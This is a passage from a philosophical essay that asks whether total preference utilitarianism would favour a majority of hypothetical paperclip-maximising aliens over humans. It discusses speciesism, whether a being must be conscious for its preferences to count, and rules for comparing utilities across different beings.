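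Tomasik asks why the chances should be equal. We could instead give a greater chance to beings with bigger brains or more power. He concludes that the veil provides no answers and only strengthens egalitarian intuitions we already have.

To see how much depends on this, suppose that we first toss a coin to decide whether you will be a human or a paperclipper, and then pick an individual of that kind at random. Your expected satisfaction is now

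½h + ½(1 − h) = ½,

whatever the human's share. The overwhelming case for clips has become a tie. With square-root preferences, you should choose an even split, which gives the human half of the resources instead of about one part in 100 million.

I'm inclined to think that drawing individuals is obviously fairer than drawing kinds, but that is because it already seems right to count individuals equally. Someone who favours humans will deny this and choose different chances. We would also have to decide which physical things are beings you might turn out to be, as Tomasik points out.

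The veil excludes human values in a different way, by requiring you to set aside what you care about now and consider only what you would want as whoever you become. But someone who values music may want it to exist even if they turn out to be a paperclipper. The thought experiment excludes this preference without giving them a reason to accept that rule.

### The charge of speciesism

Someone who favours humans can resist most of the arguments so far by refusing to count individuals equally. Critics call this speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. They ask why a being's species should affect how much its preferences count if its race or sex shouldn't.

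*Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes a passage in which Singer explains that human equality doesn't depend on people having equal intelligence, strength or moral capacity. It is a principle about how to treat people, and differences in ability don't automatically justify giving less consideration to someone's interests. This makes it hard to discount aliens merely because their minds are unlike ours. Brilliant aliens also couldn't demand extra consideration for their brilliance.

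The philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, defended a special concern for humans in "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains his argument and agrees with it in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams argues that humans are more important *to us*, as we should expect, because our ethics comes from us. He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant.

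Williams thinks his critics are in no better position. Many of them say that the ability to feel, reason, or act morally is what matters. He asks why these abilities matter. If they matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, since we also care about that. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are back to the cosmic point of view, with our own best features "being cheered on by the universe".

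He could ask the same thing about having preferences. A preference utilitarian can answer that satisfying a being's preferences matters *to that being*, whatever we care about. That is a better answer than praising our own intelligence, but it shows only that the being has a stake in what we do, not how much weight to give that stake.

Williams also says that favouring humans works differently from racism. Racists and sexists either discriminate without saying why, or give reasons that turn out to be rationalisations, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that this difference is just an accident of history, since a racist could say "he's white" and give no further reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that he admitted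 this doesn't show that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Grau's answer seems right, but Williams's admission is a large one, because we wouldn't think any better of a racist's attitude if he kept it after giving up every rationalisation.

Teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, also object that critics don't need a cosmic point of view. A person who judges that humans are not more important is judging from a human point of view, just as Williams is. The question is then which loyalties are acceptable, and Williams can't settle it by pointing out that this one is ours. The notes also distinguish the claim that human life is more valuable because it is human from the claim that it is more valuable because it creates complex cultures. The second claim could also apply to animals. It would apply to aliens too, so it favours something humans value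 without favouring humans.

### Whose side are you on?

Williams then imagines that aliens smarter and better than us arrive and conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. In the version he finds hardest, they would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams suspects people who judge everything by impartial standards would have to collaborate, because they couldn't be sure that resisting wasn't acting on one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is which side you are on.

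Williams thought resisting would be like defending a culture against outsiders who want to absorb it. He knew that people have used loyalty to their group to excuse lies and violence, but he didn't think this discredited every such loyalty. He wrote that humans' "sense of their ethical identity as a species" is not among the many things to loathe about them.

If the aliens plan to kill us, loyalty to human individuals is enough to explain why we should resist. In the painless version nobody dies, and the humans may be perfectly content afterwards, but a way of life disappears. One could object on behalf of the people who live that way, since they currently want to keep it, or one could favour human values and object because one thinks the way of life is valuable in itself. Williams speaks of loyalty to the species, which could cover either objection.

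Aliens who recognised us as moral equals would still outweigh us if each of them counted for exactly as much as each of us and there were far more of them. This limits the comfort we can take from Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post in defence of animal research, according to which advanced aliens with moral principles would recognise humans as fellow moral agents and would not experiment on us.

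In a reply to Williams that Grau quotes, Singer rejected the tribal instinct and said, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find that there was no alternative to removing our species. But if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would accept the judge's decision.

Singer clearly rejects favouring humans here. But in his case, getting rid of us prevents injustice and misery, which most humans already think are bad, so he rejects loyalty to the species without rejecting what humans value. You could agree with him about the judge and still refuse to give up the galaxy for paperclips, because nothing you care about would be gained.

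Savulescu replies that species membership is arbitrary, since it amounts to being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes. He argues that what matters is whether a being is a person, with capacities such as consciousness and rationality. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he thinks species can't be what we care about. Grau replies that we would still think of the silicon people as human, because our everyday idea of humanity isn't a biological classification. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

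Grau's reply seems good to me, but it makes Williams's position a weaker reason to discount aliens' preferences. If silicon people can be human because they live among us and share our lives, then some aliens might qualify too, and loyalty to humanity would no longer exclude them. It would still exclude a distant paperclipper that nobody has met.

Savulescu says that we may, out of self-interest, resist the aliens who want to kill us to improve the world. He thinks that self-interest and morality can give us separate reasons, so a soldier might have most reason to desert even if morality requires him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Savulescu's answer also doesn't cover people with nothing to lose, such as an old man who will die before the aliens arrive but fights for people who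 will be born later.

Savulescu also suggests that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Like Singer, he gives up loyalty to humans but keeps some human values, since he judges superiority by capacities such as rationality. A total preference utilitarian would give a cleverer alien's preferences more weight than ours only if they were stronger.

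### Can anyone take every side at once?

Impartial moralists often appeal to an ideal observer who knows everyone's situation and cares about everyone equally. Williams accused them of not taking the idea seriously. He thought someone who really took on all the world's suffering would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet.

Singer and Savulescu replied that this observer cares only about suffering. An observer who also took on everyone's happiness and the satisfaction of their desires would have no reason to destroy anything unless the bad outweighed the good. Grau thinks Williams meant his point to apply more widely, and that no amount of pleasure would console a sane person who felt so much pain.

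In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams gives another version that bears directly on preference utilitarianism. He imagines a World Agent who takes on everyone's projects as its own, and says these projects conflict so badly that the agent would be in bad shape. With a non-human majority it would be even worse off, since it would want, for example, both to play violins and to turn them all into paperclips.

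I don't think Williams's point refutes the sum, because we can add up preferences without supposing that any single mind has them all. But it weakens one reason for caring about the sum, which is Hare's hope that imagining other people's desires will make us care about them as we do about our own. If nobody could do this for a galaxy of paperclippers and humans together, we need another reason to accept the total. Williams's point also doesn't favor humans, because nobody can take on the desires of eight billion humans either.

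### How far can loyalty to humans go?

Even if loyalty to our species is legitimate, it may not justify very much. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, that a special relationship gives us stronger reasons to benefit someone or protect them from harm, but doesn't give us much more licence to harm everyone else. He has a stronger reason to help his own child than to help a stranger, but it would be absurd to think that his reason not to kill a stranger is much weaker than his reason not to kill his child.

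McMahan was writing about eating animals, but his argument applies to aliens too. Loyalty to humans might support using unclaimed resources for a human city instead of a paperclip factory, or protecting people from Williams's aliens. It would be a much weaker reason to melt down paperclips that the paperclippers already have.

McMahan adds that some relationships matter more than others. He puts being someone's parent at the strong end, and sharing a species at the weak end, along with sharing a race. If he is right, loyalty to humans could break a tie, or perhaps decide a close case. But when everyone's preferences are linear, it would have to multiply the lone human's weight by more than 9,999 to outweigh the paperclippers. A parent might feel that strongly about a child, but McMahan thinks sharing a species is a far weaker relationship.

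## Must a being be conscious for its preferences to count?

Loyalty to humans may be too weak to outweigh 9,999 paperclippers, but perhaps not all the paperclippers should count. So far they have counted simply because they want clips, whether or not they feel anything.

Carlsmith imagines two versions of Clippy, a paperclipper. The first is conscious and emotionally vulnerable. She lies awake in her robot bed, hoping for more paperclips and picturing them glinting in the sun. Carlsmith would happily make her a few, even if she never found out. The second is a mobile factory with no consciousness or emotion, whose software turns everything it owns into clips. Carlsmith quickly loses sympathy for it. He stipulates that it respects property rights, so that a fear of theft doesn't affect his reaction.

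He finds this difference hard to justify. Both versions steer the world towards more paperclips, and if preferences are what count, the factory's should apparently count too. He worries that he is favouring whichever beings he happens to sympathise with. But he isn't excited about serving an unconscious factory, or a conscious system to which nothing feels good or bad.

### From mice to thermostats and companies

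If acting as though it had a goal is enough to give something a preference, then many things have preferences. Tomasik considers a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees. Does opening the windows on a cold day frustrate its preference? Does a computer prefer to keep running when someone reaches to unplug it? Does gravity prefer that balls fall?

Tomasik thinks that by "preferences" we usually mean the desires of agents, especially conscious ones, so gravity has none. But he sees no sharp line between a thermostat and a mouse. Like a thermostat, an animal uses sensors and acts to keep a steady state, so it resembles a very complicated thermostat with feelings and memories. We could require some minimum level of feeling and memory before a being counts at all. Without a minimum, he finds it natural to give the thermostat an extremely tiny weight. He would rather thwart ten million thermostats than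 leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

Tiny weights can still add up. If a thermostat had one ten-millionth of the mouse's weight, a billion thermostats would count for as much as a hundred shivering mice. Tomasik notes that microscopic physical processes also behave a little like thermostats, and there are vastly more of them. He replies that a digital thermostat contains a small computer, a display and buttons, while a bond between two atoms is far simpler and may deserve far less weight. This reply helps only if the weight of each system falls by a larger factor than the number of systems rises.

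Companies and states raise the opposite problem, because they can be very sophisticated. A company pursues its goals strategically, and those goals may not match what anyone who works there consciously wants. Counting the company as well as its staff might also count the same people twice. Tomasik doesn't currently care about companies or governments apart from the people in them, though he isn't sure he would still hold this view after further reflection. He is more inclined to care about unconscious aliens, perhaps because he finds it easier to imagine being an alien than being a corporation. His inclination may therefore reflect what humans can easily imagine more than which systems have a claim on us.

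The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023) adds evolution to the list. Evolution seems agent-like enough to qualify, yet we don't seem obliged to spend much of our wealth on copying and storing DNA. niplav also points out that if behaviour alone shows what a system wants, any system in equilibrium has what it wants. A stone at the bottom of a hill would then be perfectly satisfied, which niplav calls nonsensical.

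### Inferring preferences from a physical structure

Harsanyi's formula starts with a list of individuals and their utilities. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without the list. If the world is purely physical, a utilitarian has to work out which parts of it are agents and what they want.

He uses a cellular automaton as a simplified universe. Each cell is in one of a limited number of states, and a rule determines every cell's next state from the present states of all the cells. A structure, s, is any finite group of cells in particular states at a particular time. A history, h, is everything that ever happens in this universe. A utility function, u, assigns a number to every history, so it represents a possible goal.

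To find out whether a structure has a certain goal, Oesterheld imagines that someone with that goal chose which structure to put there. He then asks how well this hypothesis explains the structure, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is the prior of goal u, or how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals higher priors, and he doesn't exclude banal or evil ones. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure over the others that could have occupied the same cells. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) × P(u) over all possible goals. P(u | s) is the resulting weight of goal u for this structure.

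The evidence here is the structure itself, not its past behaviour. How it would behave matters indirectly, because someone who wanted u would tend to choose a structure that would be good at bringing u about.

Suppose there are only three possible goals for the thermostat. One is having no preference, which Oesterheld represents with a utility function that gives every history the same number. The probabilities below are invented, and realistic ones would be far smaller, but only their ratios affect the result.

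| Possible goal | Prior | Chance of choosing a thermostat | Prior × chance | Weight of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 22.5 degrees | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 98% |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.02% |
| No preference | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 2% |

If the thermostat is replaced with a pebble, someone who wanted warmth or paperclips would hardly ever choose it, because other structures would serve them better. Someone with no preference is more likely to pick one. If the chance of choosing a pebble is 0.00001 for each of the first two goals and 0.0001 for no preference, "no preference" gets about 98 per cent of the weight. Oesterheld relies on this to exclude meaningless structures.

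The method also avoids treating every effect of a structure as something it wants. Entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, increases almost everywhere, so someone who wanted more of it would have little reason to choose one structure over another. The structure is therefore weak evidence of that goal.

A structure's welfare is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its weight:

U(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h).

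The total value of a history is the sum of U(s) over every structure that exists at any time. Consciousness doesn't appear in the formula. Oesterheld thinks that being alive, being a person and being conscious are very hard to define as yes-or-no properties of a physical system.

This formula counts a very large number of structures, because any group of one or more cells is a structure. Ten cells contain 1,023 such groups. A human brain would count, and so would the brain plus a hat, or the brain minus a few cells. Many of these overlapping structures may have much the same goals. A being also counts again at every moment it exists. Tomasik similarly suggests counting the moments for which a being holds an idealised preference. He admits that this might make helping old people matter more than helping young people, if the old have held their preferences for longer.

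Even a thermostat's preferences can carry a lot of weight under the formula, which has no separate discount for having a simple mind. In the example, 98 per cent of the thermostat's weight goes to a single goal, and no structure can exceed 100 per cent. How the thermostat compares with a human depends on the scale of their utility functions, a problem that Oesterheld sets aside. If every utility function ran from 0 to 1, one thermostat could count for nearly as much as one human brain at the same moment. The formula also favours the thermostat by giving simple goals higher priors. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. No possible computer could carry out the full calculation needed to check this.

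### One system, many preferences

The answer also depends on the priors, which Oesterheld accepts are ultimately subjective. A goal that is simple to describe in one programming language may be complicated to describe in another. Under a common method of assigning priors, each extra binary digit in a goal's description halves its prior, so a description ten digits longer makes the prior about a thousand times smaller.

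Charlie Steiner raises a similar difficulty in a comment on Garrabrant's post. He says humans are physical systems without utility functions, and that we assign them utility functions to model them. The best model depends partly on a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because programs have different lengths on different machines. People who choose different machines can reach an impasse about what humans "really want".

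The thermostat might want the room to be at 22.5 degrees, or it might want its sensor to read 22.5 degrees. These usually go together, but a match held near the sensor in a freezing room would satisfy the second preference and frustrate the first. The unfeeling factory might want paperclips, or it might want the number on its clip counter to rise. A preference utilitarian has to know which in order to decide whether to make clips or just change the number. If the counter has always been accurate, the factory's past behaviour may fit either preference equally well.

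Different parts of one mind can also suggest different preferences. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which a signal from the emotional centre gets reversed on its way to the motivational centre. It acts as if it wants to suffer, although its emotional centre suggests that it wants the suffering to stop. Inferring preferences from choices alone doesn't work well for humans either. As niplav notes, unless we assume people are sometimes irrational, we could interpret everyone as perfectly fulfilling their preferences at every moment.

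Consciousness may rule out some of these readings of what Clippy wants. The Clippy who lies awake pictures shining paperclips rather than a number on a counter, which is some reason to think she wants the paperclips. But consciousness doesn't always settle the question, since we still disagree about what conscious human beings really want.

### The case for requiring consciousness

Michael St. Jules, who has written about what makes things matter to different kinds of beings, assumes that a being's welfare counts morally only if the being consciously experiences some of the relevant states, or could do so in the right circumstances. On this assumption, a system that could never be conscious has no welfare that counts.

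The philosopher Luke Roelofs defends a version of the requirement that a being must be conscious for its preferences to count. Roelofs argues that when a conscious state motivates a being, it gives the being what appears, from its own point of view, to be a reason to act. Someone else can adopt this reason on the being's behalf, and the being could sincerely ask them to if it understood the idea. An unfeeling factory has no point of view, so it has no such reasons for anyone to adopt. The requirement also fits Hare's method, which asks us to imagine being in everyone else's situation, because there is nothing it would be like to be in the factory's.

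Heathwood doubts that merely pursuing a goal is enough for a being's preferences to count. He imagines a being that, like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, tries to win at chess but has no enthusiasm for winning and wouldn't mind losing. He thinks winning doesn't benefit this being, because a desire that matters must involve some genuine attraction to its object.

The view that a being must be conscious for its preferences to count is less demanding than Singer's later view that only consciously experienced events matter. On the less demanding view, the first Clippy's preference can count even if she never learns about the clips someone makes for her.

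Conscious beings also have unconscious desires, which complicates the question. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge describes experiments in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces changed how much of a drink people later consumed, but they didn't realise that anything had affected what they wanted. We also have many preferences that we aren't thinking about, such as Tomasik's example of preferring not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk.

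It would be strange if people's preferences stopped counting whenever they fell asleep, so we should probably include preferences that a being could experience consciously. But a preference may not count just because the being is conscious of something else. A paperclipper might feel pain when someone damages it, while its clip-making runs as unconsciously as our digestion. We could count its wish for the pain to stop without counting its goal of making clips.

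### Is consciousness a second value?

A preference utilitarian may object that requiring consciousness adds something new to the theory. If only satisfying preferences matters, why should it matter whether the being that has them feels anything?

A defender could answer that the factory has no preferences, because only a conscious being can want something and the factory only behaves as if it wanted clips. This keeps preference satisfaction as the only value, but it makes the disagreement partly about what "preference" means. The factory still has a goal in some sense, and someone who counts such goals will ask why they don't matter.

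The defender could instead treat consciousness as a condition on who goes into the sum:

V(x) = Σ cᵢwᵢsᵢ(x),

where cᵢ is 1 if the being is conscious in the required way and 0 if it isn't. We then have no reason to maximise consciousness for its own sake. Creating a conscious being that gets nothing it wants adds nothing to the total. But the condition still expresses a judgment about what matters, and that judgment doesn't come from the preferences we are adding up.

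A paperclipper would have no reason to accept that a being must be conscious for its preferences to count. Suppose a thousand conscious paperclippers could permanently switch off their feelings and use the energy saved to make more clips. They would all do so and go on pursuing clips as before, but if consciousness is required, their goals would no longer count. Anyone who adopted preference utilitarianism to avoid imposing their own values on others should find this uncomfortable.

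Tomasik argues that preferences may be more fundamental than experiences, because our experiences matter through how we care about them. People with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant, and he doesn't think this kind of pain is very bad. This is a good reason to doubt that experience is enough for harm by itself. But it doesn't show that a preference is enough without any experience, since harm may require both.

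Others may resist the consciousness requirement because they doubt that consciousness has a clear boundary. Tomasik thinks how narrowly we define it is partly up to us, and suggests that any sufficiently intelligent agent might count as conscious. He thinks emotion is largely a matter of tracking expected rewards and punishments, having drives, and thinking about how to achieve one's goals, and an intelligent paperclipper might do all of these. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan similarly argues that dealing with completely new situations requires many parts of the brain to work together in the way that produces consciousness. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disagrees that intelligence requires consciousness, since some theoretically optimal problem-solvers don't need an explicit concept of it. If Tomasik's suggestion is right, the requirement would exclude thermostats but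 not paperclippers intelligent enough to take over a galaxy.

### Between feeling and mere choice

There are several positions between counting only beings that feel pleasure and pain and counting everything with a goal. St. Jules distinguishes four possible types of subjective welfare, meaning welfare that depends mainly on a being's own perspective:

- Hedonic states are pleasant and unpleasant feelings.
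- Felt desires are experiences of attraction or aversion, such as hunger or fear, which draw our attention towards things.
- Belief-like preferences are judgments that something is good, bad, better or worse.
- Choice-based preferences are what a being chooses or would choose. St. Jules includes only choices under the being's voluntary control that involve conscious reasons, intentions or plans.

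One person's preferences can differ across these types. Someone with an addiction may crave a drug while believing it would be better to stop, and may no longer enjoy taking it. St. Jules thinks each of the first three types plausibly matters, but he is more sceptical about choice-based preferences.

His types suggest two paperclippers between Carlsmith's original pair. One believes that paperclips are good but feels no pleasure, sadness or craving, like an extreme version of Mr Spock from *Star Trek*. The other consciously plans to make paperclips but feels no attraction to them and doesn't believe that they matter.

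| Paperclipper | Counts if it must have feelings or felt desires | Counts if it must consciously see something as mattering | Counts if conscious choice is enough | Counts if any goal is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies awake hoping for clips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calmly believes that clips are good | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to make clips but sees no value in them | No | No | Yes | Yes |
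| Unfeeling factory | No | No | No | Yes |

St. Jules thinks the calm believer would matter, because paperclips matter *to it* even though it has no feelings about them. He is inclined to say that nothing, or at least not much, matters to the planner. But he isn't sure we can separate these cases completely, because having a goal and acting on it might be a minimal way of believing that the goal matters. If so, the planner might deserve a little weight.

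Roelofs offers a way to unite the first three types. Pleasure, craving and a judgment that something is good can all make an action seem worthwhile from a being's own point of view. This seems a better criterion than emotion alone, since someone who calmly devotes their life to a cause may care about it as much as someone who weeps over it. The criterion also doesn't require the ability to act, since a person with locked-in syndrome, who can hardly move, can still care about what happens.

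### Sad paperclippers in a box

DiGiovanni's example of boxed paperclippers helps separate the question of consciousness from the question of power. On many of the value systems he finds intuitive, we have no reason to make paperclips for them if they feel nothing, but he would care to some extent if a lack of paperclips made them really sad.

In the box, giving the paperclippers feelings changes his answer even though it gives them no power. That supports a consciousness requirement, but it may not support counting their preferences. A hedonist would also want to help sad paperclippers, because sadness is unpleasant.

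To separate these explanations, suppose we could cheer up the boxed paperclippers by falsely telling them that the universe was full of clips, and they would never discover the lie. A hedonist would have no further reason to make clips, but a preference utilitarian would, because the paperclippers want real ones. Someone who thinks the lie solves the whole problem cares about their sadness and gives no weight to their preference for clips.

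### When the majority can feel

If none of the 9,999 paperclippers is conscious, requiring consciousness removes them all from the sum, and the one remaining human should get all the resources. The requirement also removes thermostats and unfeeling factories, however many there are.

But a small conscious minority among the paperclippers can be enough to bring back the original result. Suppose only nine of them are conscious. If everyone's preferences are linear and equally strong, and the paperclippers share an aim, the total is

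V = 9(1 − h) + h = 9 − 8h,

where h is the human's share of the resources. The human should still get nothing. With square-root preferences, the human's share rises from about one part in 100 million to one part in 82. With logarithmic preferences it rises from one part in 10,000 to one in ten.

Uncertainty about consciousness weakens the requirement further. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all 9,999 paperclippers are conscious and a 99 per cent chance that none is. Their combined expected weight is about 100 times the human's. If we maximise the expected total and everyone's preferences are linear, we should turn everything into clips unless the chance that the paperclippers are conscious is below about one in 10,000.

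If we know that all the paperclippers consciously want clips, requiring consciousness doesn't exclude any of their preferences. Carlsmith sympathises with a paperclipper like this, but he is willing to make her only a limited number of clips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he writes that one can reject pure preference utilitarianism and still sometimes give other beings' preferences intrinsic weight. He can therefore care about what she wants without giving up everything else he values. Under total preference utilitarianism, however, every resource should still go to clips if there are enough conscious paperclippers and their preferences are linear in the number of clips.

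## Can the strength of human and alien preferences be compared?

If 9,999 paperclippers each want clips as strongly as one human wants gardens, the sum favours clips. But it is hard to say what would make a paperclipper's preference as strong as a human's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who said he would like to be a utilitarian but had "nowhere those utilities come from".

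### Rankings have no unit

Suppose Maria would most like the galaxy to be full of cities, then gardens, then paperclips. If we know only this ranking, we can score the three outcomes 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1, since both sets of numbers put them in the right order. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, economists have mostly used "utility" in this sense since the 1930s, where a higher number means only that someone prefers one thing to another.

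We can learn more from Maria's choices among gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between gardens for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of cities and a 30 per cent chance of paperclips. Then gardens lie seven-tenths of the way from paperclips to cities on her preference scale. We can write the scores for paperclips, gardens and cities as 0, 0.7 and 1, as 10, 17 and 20, or as 0, 7,000 and 10,000. The proportions are the same each time, but the zeros or units differ.

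If the same beings exist whatever happens, the choice of unit can change which outcome has the highest total, but the choice of zero can't. Suppose a paperclipper scores paperclips 1 and everything else 0. If Maria's scores run from 0 to 1, cities and paperclips each total 1. If her scores run from 0 to 10,000, cities total 10,000 and paperclips still total 1, even though neither Maria's preferences nor the paperclipper's have changed.

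MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an everyday example in which Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka. Their utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference is twice as strong as his. For the same reason, Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights in the sum. A preference utilitarian therefore needs a normalisation, a rule for putting different beings' preferences on one scale, before there is a total to maximise.

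### Giving everyone the same range

The simplest rule gives each being's worst possible outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Economists call the theory that adds up these scores relative utilitarianism. The limited scale prevents any one being from dominating the total by having extremely strong preferences or, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, by reporting extremely high numbers.

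Tomasik describes a being that has only two possible lives, one in which it eats 62 cookies and one in which it eats 63, and it prefers 63. Another being will either enjoy a fulfilling life or be tortured for days and then killed. Under equal range, the extra cookie matters as much as the difference between the fulfilling life and the torture. If we could help only one of these beings, we would have no reason to favor either, and two cookie-eaters would outweigh the one facing torture.

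The rule also lets options that nobody would choose affect the result. Suppose two humans prefer gardens to paperclips and one paperclipper prefers paperclips. Gardens win by 2 to 1. Now suppose there is a third option, a galaxy where humans are tortured and there are no paperclips. The humans think the drop from paperclips to torture is nine times as big as the drop from gardens to paperclips, so on their scale torture now scores 0, paperclips 0.9 and gardens 1. The paperclipper still gives 1 to paperclips and 0 to everything else. Gardens still total 2, but paperclips now total 2.8 and win.

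Torture is worse than gardens for the humans and no better for the paperclipper, so economists would call it a dominated option. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing dominated options can affect relative utilitarianism in this way. It seems backwards that the humans' ordinary wishes lose weight here because humans are capable of terrible suffering.

Some beings may have no best outcome. A paperclipper in an infinite universe, for example, might always want another clip. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that equal range is the only right way to compare preferences, but that it works only for preferences with a top and a bottom. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a forum summary of his argument, explains that without these limits, every option has an infinite distance above and below it for everyone, so comparison fails.

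### Giving everyone an equal say

MacAskill and his co-authors reject equal range because it gives too much influence to all-or-nothing views. They mostly discuss moral theories, but they think their arguments apply to people too. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent sure of a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if she is only 0.000001 per cent sure of the second theory. An alien with an all-or-nothing preference would have a similar advantage over humans, who care about many degrees of better and worse.

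Their alternative is to equalise variance, a measure of how spread out a being's scores are. Variance is the average squared distance between each option's score and the being's average score. Dividing each being's scores by the square root of their variance, called the standard deviation, gives every being the same spread.

The choice between these rules can decide who wins. Suppose three aliens and two humans score ten options. Each alien gives the same five options a 1 and the other five a 0. Both humans give a 1 to the same one option, which the aliens score 0, and a 0 to everything else.

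An alien's average score is 0.5, and every option is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. A human's average is 0.1. One option is 0.9 above it and nine are 0.1 below it, so the variance is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Rule | Total for an option the aliens want | Total for the option the humans want |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
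| Equal variance | 3 × 1/0.5 = 6 | 2 × 1/0.3 = 6.67 |

The aliens win under equal range, but the humans win under equal variance, because equal variance gives more weight to a liked option when a being likes only one option in ten than when it likes half of them. With a fourth alien, the total for the alien options would be 8, and the aliens would win under both rules.

MacAskill and his co-authors defend equal variance as a way to give everyone an equal say. One of their arguments treats a being's scores as a point in space, with an axis for each option. Beings that are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the result, and their points lie on the line where every score is the same. The further a point is from this line, the more say the being has. If we measure distance in the ordinary way, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance.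 But if we measure it by the largest gap along any one axis, the same argument supports equal range. MacAskill and his co-authors concede that the ordinary measure isn't obviously the right one.

Their other argument comes from voting. Suppose we give one being a tiny amount of extra weight and know nothing about what the other voters want. Equal variance is the only rule of this kind under which the being's expected gain is the same whoever it is. They tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best of the statistical rules. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, is less confident. He writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense, because they didn't find a rule that was clearly the best.

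### When the list of options changes

If each of the two beings has two equally likely outcomes, giving their scores equal variance still makes the extra cookie matter as much as avoiding torture, because the gap between the two scores is the same for both beings.

The result also depends on which options we list. If we remove the four options that nobody wants from the ten-option example, the aliens like five of the remaining six and the humans like one. Both now have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the aliens win by about 8.05 to 5.37. As Armstrong notes, any rule of this kind will sometimes let irrelevant options affect the result, unless it makes one party a dictator or can choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. With the same exceptions, any such rule will also sometimes let beings gain by lying about what they want.

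With only two options, both rules amount to a majority vote. Dorothy opposes domino towers twice as strongly as Chris wants them. If the only question is whether to build the towers, each of them has one option at the top of the scale and one at the bottom, so they tie despite the difference in strength.

Majority votes can also produce cycles. Suppose one being ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. MacAskill and his co-authors prove that every statistical rule leads to cycles like this if we apply it separately to each choice. They therefore recommend setting the scales once, using all the options that could ever arise and weighting each by how probable it was before there was any evidence.

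Giving everyone's preferences equal variance requires a probability for every possible option, and humans and aliens may disagree about the probabilities. The authors reply that we already need an agreed set of probabilities to add up preferences consistently. That seems fair, but the choice of probabilities matters a great deal, because equal variance favours beings that like only rare outcomes. A galaxy of gardens and a galaxy of paperclips are both very unusual arrangements of matter, and there is no reason to expect that humans will always have the pickier preferences.

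A being could also do worse by accepting the rule than by refusing to cooperate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a two-player example in which one player should expect to lose from a compromise based on equal variance. In the example with ten options, the three aliens get nothing, so they would have been better off with any chance of choosing for themselves. This is a serious fault in a treaty, but perhaps not in a moral theory, since a moral theory can require sacrifices.

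A deeper difficulty is that these rules give a being that hardly cares what happens as much say as one that cares desperately. MacAskill and his co-authors recognise that someone might use the rules for fairness, to limit the influence of beings with extreme preferences, without claiming that everyone's preferences are equally strong. But total preference utilitarianism weights preferences by their strength, so if there are facts about strength, a rule that ignores them belongs to a different theory.

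### Measuring feelings and brains

Tomasik responds to the cookie case by weighting preferences by the intensity of the feelings involved. This gives the answer most people want, since torture feels much worse than missing a cookie. But we can't observe another being's feelings directly.

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, argues that the data about animals fit more than one conclusion about how their welfare compares. If one animal cries out more than another, it may be in more pain, or it may just cry more readily. *The Welfare Range Table* agrees with the researcher Jason Schukraft that there are no good direct measures for comparing the intensity of good and bad feelings between species, so researchers use indirect ones. One difficulty is working out the most intense feeling a species could plausibly have, which *The (Ψ) Interspecific Affect GPT* calls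 the ceiling question. An animal in the worst pain it can feel may still be in pain that is mild by human standards. Bob Fischer's book *Weighing Animal Welfare* attempts such comparisons, but there is still no accepted method for making them.

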